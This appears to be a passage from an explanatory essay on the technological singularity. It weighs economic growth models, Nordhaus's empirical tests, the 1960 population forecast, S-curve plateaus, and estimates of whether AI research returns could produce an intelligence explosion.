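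His candidate for the next cause is machinery that replaces human labour. Such machinery could affect the whole economy because about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, whereas an invention that affects only one sector cannot. He estimated that even a revolution in manufacturing would matter little, because the capital used there accounted for less than 10% of American output. He thought the first of these machines would most likely be uploads, which he calls whole brain emulations. Factories could make such workers far faster than families can raise and educate people, and the workers would get cheaper as computers did. Faster growth would then fund more work on computers.

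Hanson writes that machines able to do most important mental tasks about as well as people would be enough for the singularity he describes, even if they never became more intelligent. That singularity could therefore occur without superintelligence or an intelligence explosion.

It also has no prediction horizon, since he describes life in the new era. Companies would train a few machine workers intensively and copy the best of them, so trillions of workers might descend from a handful of people. The number of workers would rise faster than wealth, pushing machine wages down to the cost of a tiny body, a little energy and a network connection. People could no longer live on wages if machines did every job better, but the value of any land or shares they owned would grow about as fast as the economy. These are ordinary arguments about supply and demand, and critics can dispute each step.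 They may well be wrong, particularly if the first capable machines are not copies of human brains.

### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus asked what an economist should expect to see if a singularity were approaching. Rapid progress in computing need not raise growth in the economy as a whole, he noted, because people also need food, energy and housing. Its effect depends on how easily information technology can replace other things, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of 1.25 between computers and labour means that when computers become 1% cheaper relative to labour, firms raise their ratio of computers to workers by 1.25%. If the elasticity is above 1, spending shifts towards the input that is getting cheaper, and the fast-improving part of the economy comes to dominate. If it is below 1, the slow-improving part dominates, and better computers eventually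 make almost no difference to growth.

In Nordhaus's worked example, the labour force is constant, information capital (such as computers and software) becomes 10% more effective each year, and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth looks normal for decades, then rises sharply after about 70 years. Nearly all income goes to the owners of capital, yet wages are also rising by 200% a year by year 80. In the long run the growth rate grows exponentially, so output follows the same kind of double exponential as Kurzweil's curve. For practical purposes, Nordhaus defined the singularity as the time when the economy grows by more than 20% a year, doubling in under four years.

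He then looked for signs of this process in American data, most of which ended between 2012 and 2015. The 2017 revision replaced some of the original tests.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What the data showed | 2015 result | 2017 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend more of their money on goods with fast-rising productivity | A slight shift the other way | Negative | Negative, but no longer a test of singularity |
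| Productivity growth speeds up | 1.0% a year in 2000–2014, far below the 1950s peak | Negative | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive, but about a century away | Positive, but about a century away |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster relative to wages | The fall slowed from 1.5% a year in the 1990s to 0.5% in 2000–2012 | Negative | Not used |
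| The capital stock rises ever faster relative to output | It fell slightly relative to output | Negative | Negative |
| Information capital makes up more of all capital | Software, research and other intellectual property rose from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Positive, but over a century away | Positive, but over a century away |
| Wages grow faster | 2.0% a year in the 1990s, 1.1% in 2000–2013 | Negative | Not used |
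| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above 1) | Close to 1, and too uncertain to tell which side | Not used | Ambiguous |
| Hidden gains from computing show up as faster productivity growth in other industries | No broad rise | Not used | Negative |

Nordhaus dropped the consumer test as evidence of a singularity because a shift in spending can at most raise overall growth to the rate of the fastest sector. Only substitution in production lets growth keep rising. The positive results are also weak, because part of the rise in capital's share may come from housing or measurement error, and computers made up a smaller part of the capital stock in 2012 than in 1990.

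The journal version, Nordhaus (2021), kept the tentative conclusion that the singularity is not near and presented the tests as a source of early warning. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* later compared American growth with Kurzweil's forecasts and found no obvious rise above trend, which agrees with that conclusion. The only years with real growth above 3.5% were 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic recession. It did not repeat the tests on capital and its share of income, the ones that came out positive.

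Critics doubt how much warning the tests would give. In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on an effective altruism forum, one participant objected that the tests rest on a small amount of short-term data and a very particular picture of technological change, but still counted them as some evidence against a singularity soon. Hanson noted in his blog post *Failed Singularity Model* that the data contradicted four of the six supply-side predictions in the 2015 paper. This could mean that a singularity is far off, or that it would arrive in a way Nordhaus's model leaves out.

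Hanson's model illustrates the second possibility. In his example of a future shift, the new mode raises the growth rate by less than 0.4% of its usual value in 2040 and by 6% in 2041. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. Measurements from 2039 would show nothing unusual, and extending their trends by a century would give the wrong answer. A better sign might be a small sector that keeps growing far faster than everything else. Scientific journals, for instance, doubled every 15 years from about 1750, when world output took roughly a century to double. But Hanson points out that most fast-growing sectors slow down before they transform anything, so this sign would produce many false alarms.

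### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to follow the pattern of earlier technological transformations. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so they accept that AI may transform the economy. But they reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. They use "normal" to describe current AI, predict its foreseeable future and recommend how people should treat it.

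Their prediction depends on separating the stages through which a technology takes effect. In slides on the same argument, Narayanan distinguishes invention, innovation and diffusion. A large language model is an invention, and a code editor built around it is an innovation. Diffusion starts when individuals use the editor to make simple apps, and continues as people adapt their habits and organisations to it. He sees a big gap between models and products, and warns that a model's test scores do not show whether products based on it are useful.

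Electricity shows how long the last stage can take. Many factory owners first used an electric motor to replace the steam engine, and gained little. The large gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories around many small motors and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades for similar reasons. If they are right, growth would not jump suddenly even if AI capabilities did.

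*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a published reply by oliviahelens, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. A slow start is indeed compatible with a new growth mode, since industrial growth also took more than a century to reach its full rate. The reply concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but suggests that AI might change what it means to be human more than any technology before it. That could be true even if Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow economic change were accurate, so the two sides disagree less about the next decade than their titles suggest.

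They disagree more about whether AI could eventually do the work of adoption itself. In 2017, Nordhaus contrasted steam and electricity, which multiplied what human workers could do, with a singularity, which would replace human intelligence. Cutting an aircraft's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but once no pilot is needed, the number of pilots no longer limits output. Superintelligent machines might also automate further tasks themselves. Factory owners needed decades to reorganize around electric motors, but that would be a poor guide to the speed of AI adoption if a sufficiently capable AI system could redesign the workplace itself. Laws, safety testing and customers' trust would still take time, so faster redesign would shorten the delay without removing it.

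The normal-technology view is therefore closest to the post-industrial row below, though its supporters don't have to accept all of Bell's account. The last row describes growth that levels off at a ceiling.

| Type of change | Growth path | Driver | What people can forecast | End state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction horizon | Any speed | Decisions by minds greater than human ones | Physical limits and some broad outcomes, but few particular choices | Depends on what those minds want |
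| Intelligence explosion | AI capability rises at an increasing rate for a time | AI systems that design better AI systems | Perhaps the pace of the loop, but less about what follows | Superintelligence, if the loop runs far enough |
| New growth mode | A jump to a much higher but steady percentage rate | A new way of producing that affects the whole economy | The new rate, roughly, and some social effects; the date only poorly | Fast, finite growth until another mode or a limit |
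| Post-industrial change | Steady or slowing | Theoretical knowledge and demand for services | Broad trends over decades, but not particular events | A service economy that people still run |
| Plateau | Fast at first, then slower and slower | Early gains that feed on themselves, then a shortage of resources, ideas or demand | The ceiling, more reliably once growth has begun to slow | A high level with little further growth |

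## What if growth accelerates and then levels off?

Bacteria in a dish double at regular intervals until they run short of food, and then their numbers level off. The S-shaped curve they follow, called logistic growth, is the simplest model of a plateau. It adds one factor to the equation for exponential growth:

rate of change of A = k × A × (1 − A/M)

Here M is the ceiling. While A is a tiny fraction of M, the bracket is close to 1 and A grows by nearly the constant percentage k. When A reaches half of M, its percentage growth rate has fallen to half of k, but its yearly gain is largest. After that, the yearly gains shrink towards zero.

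### Why a ceiling is hard to see from below

In the table, A starts at 1 and k is 0.1 a year.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.72 | 2.71 | 2.67 |
| 20 | 7.39 | 7.34 | 6.95 |
| 30 | 20.1 | 19.7 | 16.9 |
| 50 | 148 | 129 | 60 |
| 70 | 1,097 | 523 | 92 |
| 100 | 22,026 | 957 | 99.6 |

After 20 years the three values are within about 6% of one another, but by year 100 the largest is more than 200 times the smallest. A logistic curve falls below the matching exponential by roughly the fraction of the ceiling it has reached, so it is about 1% lower at 1% of the ceiling and about 10% lower at 10%. If measurements are typically off by 7%, an observer can't easily detect the ceiling until A has reached about 7% of it, when A can double fewer than four more times. A long run of careful measurements could reveal the ceiling sooner, but only if growth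 would otherwise have been almost perfectly exponential.

### The population forecast of 1960

Growth can accelerate and then level off without following a logistic curve. World population growth, for example, accelerated for centuries before it began to slow. The best-known attempt to extrapolate that acceleration was *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), which made a forecast for 2026. *Doomsday* started from the logistic equation and argued that it was the wrong equation for human populations.

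Their model depends on what they called productivity, the birth rate minus the death rate. In logistic growth, productivity falls as the population grows, because its members compete for food and are easier for predators to find. Logistic curves fit fruit flies in milk bottles reasonably well. But people can communicate and form coalitions, and the three researchers treated a closely connected humanity as a single player in a game against nature. A bigger coalition might be better at overcoming hazards and raising living standards, so productivity might rise with population. The researchers assumed that productivity was proportional to some power of the population and estimated that power from historical data.

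They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ almost to 1958, after discarding any that seemed to be copies of others. The best fit was:

N = 179 billion / (years left)^0.99

"Years left" means the time until 2026.87, or mid-November 2026, plus or minus 5.5 years. The fit implies that productivity was almost exactly proportional to population, so the growth exponent p is about 2 and the curve is a hyperbola. Population doubles each time about half of the remaining time passes. The formula's average error was about 7%.

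Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne, with the evidence available in his day, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They also ran the formula backwards. It gives a plausible-sounding 200,000 people a million years ago, but it already fails at the early end of its range, where it puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

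The choice of 13 November was partly a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday. According to Time, he did not really believe the population would become infinite, and wanted to show that any population growing at an accelerating rate is heading for trouble. The paper proposed a "peoplo-stat", a set of controls to hold the average family to just over two children.

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
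|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | About 3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | A little over 6 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | Nearly 8 billion |
| 2023 | 47 billion | 8.06 billion |

In 2000, forty years after publication, the formula's estimate was only about 12% too high. By 2020, it was more than three times the actual population. The earliest date within the margin of error passed in May 2021. At the start of October 2026, six weeks before the predicted day, the formula gives 1.4 trillion people, while the real figure is a little over 8 billion.

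The growth rate showed that the forecast was failing much earlier than the total did. The formula implies growth of 1.5% a year in 1960, 3.7% in 2000 and 14% in 2020. Actual growth peaked at just over 2% in the 1960s and had fallen to about 1.3% by 2000. The total could still seem to fit the forecast for decades after the acceleration had ended.

### What broke the feedback

The hyperbola depends on a loop in which more people produce more inventions, inventions provide more food and better health, and these allow more people to survive and have children. The last link failed in the twentieth century, when parents chose to have fewer children than they could afford to raise as their countries grew richer. Demographers call the fall in death rates, followed by a fall in birth rates, the demographic transition.

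The loop would have broken even without that choice, because people can reproduce only so fast. Growth of 14% a year requires births equal to at least 14% of the population. Women of childbearing age make up about a quarter of the world's people, so more than half of those women would have to give birth every year.

Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, repeated the analysis with data from 10,000 BC to 2023, plotting 1 divided by the population against time. On this graph, a hyperbola is a straight line that falls to zero on the date of the singularity. The line is nearly straight from about 1800 to 2000 and points to 2030, close to the old forecast. After 2000 the data bend away from the line and never reach zero.

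Yakovenko also found that the hyperbola describes only the period after about 1700. Before then, population followed a slower curve, close to exponential at first, that would not have reached infinity until the year 3130. Around 1693 the speed of growth roughly quadrupled, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and the large-scale use of fossil fuels. In support, he shows that atmospheric carbon dioxide rose with population from 1700 to 2000, by about 18 parts per million for each extra billion people. This doesn't prove that fossil fuels caused the population growth, since more people also burn more fuel, and in his equations each drives the other.

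Yakovenko argues that hyperbolic growth has to break down when the growth time falls to about a human lifespan. The growth time is how long the population would take to grow 2.7-fold at its current rate, and on a hyperbola it equals the number of years left before the population would become infinite. It was 300 years three centuries ago and 200 years two centuries ago, and it is now shorter than a human lifespan. Yakovenko supports his argument with an analogy to turbulent fluids, where regular patterns also stop at some smallest scale, and does not derive it from births and deaths. But it fits the biology, because each round of the loop requires children to grow up. This sets a minimum generation time, the condition that rules out a finite-time singularity in Ord's theorem.

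Yakovenko's forecast is less convincing than his account of the past. He expects population to peak at 8.23 billion in 2030 and fall to 5.82 billion by 2062, whereas the United Nations expects a peak in the mid-2080s. The population was 8.06 billion in 2023, and if it grows by about 70 million a year, it will pass his maximum in about 2026. His peak also depends on the formula he chose to keep the curve finite at the singularity. The Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza had proposed another, in which population levels off and stays high. Yakovenko rejects it because it puts the fastest growth on the singularity date, while actual yearly gains had already peaked by about 2000. The singularity date is also uncertain, since an earlier analysis he cites fitted curves to the data up to 2000 with singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050. Hyperbolic growth has clearly ended, but the data do not yet show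 whether a long plateau or a steep decline will follow.

### Could AI restore the loop?

The world economy's doubling time shortened for most of recorded history and stopped shortening around 1960, at about the time population growth peaked. One explanation is that extra output had fed extra people, some of whom had new ideas that raised output further. Once extra output no longer led to more births, it no longer increased the supply of inventors in the same way. Industrial machines did not make up for this, because a machine such as a tractor can replace many farm workers but can't come up with new ideas.

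If AI systems can do research, economic growth could pay for more computers to run more artificial researchers, whose discoveries would produce further growth. As in Ord's labour explosion, this would require many AI systems, but they would not have to be more intelligent than people. They also would not have to grow up, so the limit that ended hyperbolic population growth would not apply to them.

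This is a good reason not to treat the failed population forecast as proof that growth can never accelerate again, but it depends on a disputed reading of the last sixty years. The number of researchers kept growing after 1960, as rich countries sent far more people to university and put a larger share of them into research, yet economic growth did not speed up. That suggests new ideas were becoming harder to find, a problem that would also affect artificial researchers. The loop also needs AI to do every essential part of research, since otherwise the number of people available for the remaining parts would limit it. Even a restored loop would be limited by its slowest step, probably building chip factories and power stations, so it might bring back accelerating growth only for a time.

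### Futures in which the singularity never comes

In a plateau scenario, growth levels off before anyone creates a greater-than-human mind. Vinge's 1993 essay describes one that could follow if brains proved far more powerful than most computer scientists believed, or if machine minds proved impossible. He suggested that computer hardware would then stop improving in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the design work needed for further improvement. The result would be much like Stent's golden age, with very powerful machines and no further progress. Stent had allowed that the development of greater-than-human intelligence would be enough to overturn his forecast. Hardware did not stop improving in the early 2000s.

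In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) saw software as the obstacle instead. In his "Age of Failed Dreams" scenario, programmers never learn to exploit the hardware they have. Large automation projects fail so badly that their owners abandon them. Customers then see no reason to buy faster chips, manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law ends although no physical barrier is in sight. Research on new materials also stagnates, partly because it relied on each new generation of computers. By 2040, ageing enthusiasts in retirement homes are asking what happened to the singularity. The earlier *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (2005) describes a milder version in which hardware and software reach an equilibrium and programmers hope to finally have time to do things properly.

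In these scenarios, one bottleneck halts growth in several fields at once. A software bottleneck looks less likely than it did in 2007, because AI systems now write much of the code at some leading companies. But writing code is only part of what Vinge thought might fail, and large automation projects could still disappoint.

A plateau could last only if civilisation also avoided catastrophe. Vinge sketched three long-run futures: a return to the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War, a peaceful golden age like Stent's, and a "Wheel of Time" in which disasters repeatedly destroy civilisation and people rebuild it. He found the Wheel of Time much more plausible than the golden age, but still considered the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome.

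In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) treated a plateau as one of four families of futures, along with extinction, recurrent collapse and a "posthuman" condition in which technology fundamentally changes what people are. He distinguished a plateau near the present level from one that follows considerable further growth.

He thought the first was implausible because it would mean that humanity had reached its final condition just when change was unusually fast. He calculated that if growth continued at the pace of the previous half-century, the world would be seven times richer by 2050 and almost fifty times richer by 2100.

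Bostrom saw no law of physics that would cause the second kind of plateau, in which technology stops just short of a posthuman condition. He thought difficulty alone would not cause it, because people who can solve a problem in small steps will eventually finish it. Difficulty could stop them permanently only if the necessary systems were so complex and so intolerant of error that nobody could build them by trial and error or test their parts separately. He asked sceptics whether they doubted that a technology was possible or only that it would come soon, and whether they would still doubt it after 200 years, or 10,000.

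This is a reasonable argument against a permanent plateau, but it gives little reason to rule out a long one. If progress stalled in 2035 and resumed in 2300, Bostrom's long-run view could still be correct, but no one alive today would see a singularity. A pause that long would refute forecasts such as Kurzweil's, which give dates within decades.

### Modis, Kurzweil and stacked S-curves

Modis, whose collection of historical turning points Kurzweil replotted, claims in *There Will Be No Singularity* (2011) that every exponential curve describing a real growth process is the early part of a logistic curve, or S-curve. He places the "knee" of such a curve, where growth begins to look explosive, at no more than about 13% of its ceiling. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, he concludes that if Kurzweil is right that humanity is now at the knee, only about a tenfold rise is still to come.

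No physical quantity probably grows forever, but growth doesn't always follow a logistic curve. Human population, for example, grew faster than exponentially for centuries, which an ordinary logistic curve never does.

The tenfold estimate is weaker. As Anil Seth pointed out, an exponential curve looks steep ahead from every point on it, so what looks like a knee does not show how far away the ceiling is. The 13% figure does not limit future growth either, since a curve at 13% of its ceiling can still rise about 7.7-fold and one at 1% can rise a hundredfold. To support the tenfold estimate, Modis needs evidence that growth has already begun to fall below the exponential.

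Modis says that the growth of American output is no longer exponential. According to Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*, his curve of historical milestones puts the fastest change at around 1990. He also pointed out that an exponential fitted to past milestones predicted more of them in 2025 than in the entire twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, because although AI progressed rapidly in 2025, the year did not match a century that included nuclear energy, the transistor and the discovery of the structure of DNA. This does not confirm a peak in 1990, since other curves also avoid predicting an absurd total for 2025, and the result depends on what counts as a milestone. In *The Singularity Myth*, he accuses Kurzweil of imprecise definitions and of neglecting uncertainty, but the same criticism applies to Modis's own milestones.

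Kurzweil addresses this in his law of accelerating returns. He argues that new methods replace those that reach their limits, so overall progress can keep rising even if each method follows an S-curve. Computing has worked like this so far. The switch to fossil fuels may be another example, since population was growing much more slowly when it happened.

Whether the stack keeps growing exponentially depends on the size of each new curve and when it arrives. Suppose each technology has a ceiling ten times as high as the last. If a new one takes over every ten years, the stack grows by about 26% a year for as long as replacements keep coming. If each takes twice as long to arrive as the one before, the percentage growth rate falls towards zero. The gains might also shrink. If the first new technology multiplies performance by 10 and each later factor is the square root of the one before (3.2,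 then 1.8, and so on), the stack can never exceed 100 times its starting level.

Kurzweil has a good answer to anyone who treats the limit of one technology as the limit of all progress. But his answer depends on large new technologies arriving in time to replace the old ones, and past replacements do not guarantee future ones. If the replacements become smaller or arrive later, overall progress can also follow an S-curve and level off.

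### A fast climb to a high plateau

Ord combines acceleration, steady growth and a ceiling in a single outline of how an intelligence explosion might go:

- **Phase 0:** human researchers improve AI at a steady percentage rate.
- **Phase 1:** AI systems take over more of the research and shorten each round of improvement, so the growth rate climbs.
- **Phase 2:** AI systems do all the research, but the rounds cannot get any shorter. Growth is exponential again, at a much faster rate.
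- **Phase 3:** improvements run out and capability levels off.

Growth is faster than exponential only in phase 1, which ends when the rounds reach a minimum length. That could happen long before AI reaches any limit on its capability. Exponential growth in phase 2 also depends on each round multiplying capability by the same factor. If each round added a fixed amount, capability would grow linearly instead. Ord thinks the constant factor is quite plausible, but he offers the sequence of phases as a possibility and does not fit it to data.

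He also warns that growth could level off far below the limits of intelligence itself, for example because training data is missing on some subjects or because the first AI system in the series has a weakness that its successors inherit. Two intelligence explosions could therefore end at different levels.

A ceiling limits how high capability can rise, but not how quickly. Suppose capability doubles every month at the start of phase 2 and the ceiling is a million times the starting level. On a logistic curve, capability reaches half the ceiling in about 20 months. It climbs from 10% to 90% of the ceiling in just over six months, however high the ceiling is. Making the ceiling 10,000 times higher would delay the halfway point by only about 13 months.

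Growth that is still accelerating when it meets the ceiling can be more abrupt. In the hyperbolic example, A starts at 1, grows by 10% a year at first and would become infinite after ten years. If we add a ceiling of 1,000, using the same bracket as in the logistic equation, A takes almost ten years to reach 100, then rises to 900 in about seven weeks. A minimum time per round would slow this rise, but it would still be very sudden if rounds took only days.

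People living through rapid growth towards a very high plateau could find it hard to distinguish from a singularity. AI could surpass the best human minds while growth is still steep, before any limit is visible in the data. That would meet Vinge's condition, even if growth later levelled off.

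## Can diminishing returns stop an intelligence explosion?

Good gave no reason why each new machine should find as much to improve as the one before. In most research, including AI research, the easy discoveries come early. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that can be made only once. Developers have already removed duplicated text from the web pages they use as training data, and they have corrected the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. Later gains take more work, but better AI systems can also do more work, so an explosion depends on whether the amount of research they can do grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvement.

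### The research equation

Jones's 1995 model of research, which Ord also starts from, describes this race. It belongs to semi-endogenous growth theory, in which technology comes from deliberate research and lasting growth requires an ever larger research effort. Its main equation is:

rate of change of A = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

In the AI version, A is the efficiency of AI software, R is research effort, and δ is a constant that sets the pace. As before, λ accounts for duplicated work and β for ideas getting harder to find. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make only about 1.5 times as much progress. The percentage growth rate of A is δ × R^λ / A^β, so if β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 29% unless research effort rises.

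With a fixed number of human researchers, only the denominator, A^β, grows, so the growth rate keeps falling. If AI systems do the research on fixed hardware, research labour R rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^λ / A^β. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, because the extra labour then outweighs the extra difficulty.

The returns parameter r is λ divided by β. It is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, where 200 people working for a year count as twice as much effort as 100. An r above 1 means that progress accelerates, and corresponds to a growth exponent p above 1. (Ord's paper uses the letter r for that exponent.)

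Suppose λ is 1, the hardware is fixed, AI systems do all the research, and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. Each later doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | About 35% longer | 20 months | 87 months | 27 years |
| 1 | Equally long | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
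| 1.3 | About 15% shorter | 3.2 months | 1.4 months | 2.7 years |

Fairly small differences in r determine whether ten doublings, which make the software 1,024 times as efficient, take a few years or a generation. More duplication would narrow the gap between the rows. For example, if λ were 0.6 and r stayed the same, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last in the top row and 9% less time in the bottom row.

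### How quickly ideas get harder to find

The best-known evidence on diminishing returns comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Bloom, Jones and colleagues compared the growth of various technologies with the research effort behind them, and found that research productivity, the growth achieved per researcher, was falling in almost every case they examined. In the American economy as a whole, it halved about every 13 years. Doubling the density of computer chips came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

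These figures show that β is above zero, but an explosion requires only that β be smaller than λ. Chip density doubled about 21 times between the early 1970s and the mid-2010s, while research effort doubled just over four times. Each doubling of effort therefore led to about five doublings of density, which puts r at about 5, even though ideas in chip design got much harder to find. No explosion followed, because better chips did not produce more chip engineers.

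Returns in the wider economy look far worse. Bloom and colleagues estimate that β is about 3 for the United States if λ is 1, which gives an r of about 0.3. Falling research productivity is compatible with either outcome. The question is whether AI software is more like computer chips or the economy as a whole.

### Estimates for AI software

To estimate r, researchers divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) did this for computer chess. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) compared several areas of AI. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) includes an estimate for language models. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) started from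 computer vision and made several adjustments.

| Estimate | Data | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of AI software | None | 1–4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |

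The last row involves the most judgement. In the original data, the computing power needed to train a vision system to a given standard halved about 1.4 times for each doubling of the research workforce. Davidson and Houlden changed this figure in five steps:

- **Up to 2.8**, because more efficient training also produces more capable systems. They guessed that such a system is worth twice as many doublings of the AI workforce as the efficiency figure alone implies.
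- **Up to 4**, to include improvements made after the main training stage.
- **Down to 3**, because computing power for experiments has been growing and would be fixed in a software explosion.
- **Down to 1.7**, because past researchers could pick easy improvements each time larger hardware became available. An estimate that partly allows for this found efficiency doubling every 16 months instead of every nine.
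- **Down to 1.2**, because returns probably worsen as software approaches its limits.

Without the upward steps, the two steps that follow them would lower r to about 0.6, even before the final reduction. Whether progress accelerates therefore depends largely on how many extra copies of an AI researcher a smarter one is worth. Davidson and Houlden's only evidence on this came from small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity.

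They give about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate, at least at first. This figure follows from their range, because about 58% of the distance from 0.4 to 3.6 lies above 1 on the logarithmic scale they use.

Ho and Whitfill consider the data poor for both research effort and its results. All these estimates also come from a period when people did the research and hardware kept improving. The central values are close enough to 1 that nobody can confidently predict or rule out acceleration.

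### When more AI researchers are not enough

The research equation treats effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, finds this implausible. Under the equation, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

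Tadepalli instead divides AI research into many tasks. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work AI can do on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. A software intelligence explosion requires both to improve quickly enough, and each has its own version of r that must exceed 1.

Efficiency alone fails because people must still do some of the tasks. Even if AI can do 90% of them and has unlimited computing power, the remaining 10% limit research. The limit depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, or how easily one can replace another. If the elasticity is zero, research can rise to at most ten times what the human staff could do alone. With Tadepalli's preferred value of 0.61, the limit is about 370 times. No one has measured this elasticity for AI research, and Tadepalli takes the value from a model of the whole economy.

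Greater capability alone is not enough for an intelligence explosion, because an AI system that learns to do more tasks has to spread the same computing power over all of them. Only greater efficiency increases the number of AI workers the hardware can run.

Tadepalli averages four measures of how fast the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance falls, and finds that efficiency improves by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Research staff at leading AI companies grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year. From these rates, Tadepalli estimates an efficiency return of 1.07, meaning that efficiency doubles 1.07 times for each doubling of research staff.

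He measures capability by METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to more computing power. He uses tasks that METR had timed human experts on to estimate how AI research time is divided between short and long tasks. He concludes that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. He estimates the capability return at 3.45, well above the threshold.

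Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from the ranges he considered plausible:

| Result | Share of combinations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1, so an explosion occurs | 49% |
| Only capability high enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency high enough | 7% |
| Neither high enough | 7% |

He warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose to span the published evidence. He puts more weight on the finding that efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of combinations. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, far more than knowing any other input.

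His four measures of efficiency differ widely. The one he trusts most, based on the price of running AI systems on graduate-level science questions, would by itself give a return of 1.36. The lowest would give about 0.1, and comes from researchers who retrained older designs and found that most of the efficiency gains from 2012 to 2023 depended on scale. Improvements that worked at any scale raised efficiency by a factor of only 2.6 over that period. If future gains also depend on ever larger hardware, an explosion on fixed hardware looks unlikely. But AI companies already have far more hardware than anyone had in 2012, and they may not have found all the improvements possible at their current scale.

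The capability return looks safer, but its estimate of how research time is spread relies on just 15 tasks longer than four hours. Either counting tasks longer than one hour instead or setting the elasticity between tasks to zero lowers the return to about 1.4. Making both changes lowers it to about 0.5, and then the human tasks would prevent an explosion.

### Do experiments need more computing power?

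Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that AI researchers also need to test their ideas. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* points out that a model in which intellectual work alone drives progress overstates the case for an explosion if better software does not greatly reduce the computing power needed for experiments.

Past growth in computing power may also have inflated the estimates of r. One of Ho and Whitfill's calculations counts computing power for experiments as a research input, which means total inputs grew more than threefold a year. Dividing Tadepalli's efficiency growth by this faster input growth lowers the return from 1.07 to 0.8.

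Davidson and Houlden include experiments in their model, where research effort is proportional to labour^α × compute^(1 − α) and α is about one half. If computing power is fixed, doubling the AI workforce raises research effort by only 41%. Their r is therefore λ × α / β, which is lower than λ / β, and their estimate of 1.2 already includes this reduction.

Davidson and Houlden imagine AI replacing each researcher with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast. This multiplies intellectual labour by 900, but with λ at 0.6 their formula gives only a 15-fold speed-up in software progress. Faster thinking contributes a factor of 5.5 and the extra copies only 2.8, because copies working in parallel duplicate effort. Davidson and Houlden's median estimate is lower, at eight-fold, partly because earlier AI systems will already have made some of the easy improvements.

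Their formula has an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between labour and computing power. Enough labour can then make up for any shortage of computing power, though each further reduction in computing power takes more labour to offset. With an elasticity below 1, fixed computing power would limit research effort however many AI researchers there were.

The evidence on this elasticity points both ways. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, obtained two very different estimates, which Tadepalli reports:

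- **2.58, with a standard error of 0.34**, when they counted all the computing power used for research. Labour can then replace computing power easily.
- **−0.10, with a standard error of 0.18**, when they counted experiments at the scale of the leading models. This is effectively zero, so extra researchers would achieve nothing without more computing power.

The dispute is therefore about whether small experiments can replace large ones. AI researchers interviewed for the forecast *AI 2027* thought they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of their computing power, which suggests they could adapt fairly well. But they were guessing about conditions they had not worked under.

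Davidson and Houlden add that the number of experiments at the scale of the leading models did not grow much in the past either, because the models grew along with the hardware. Progress still continued. This is a good reason to doubt that fixed hardware would cripple research, but it does not show that adding many more researchers would speed it up.

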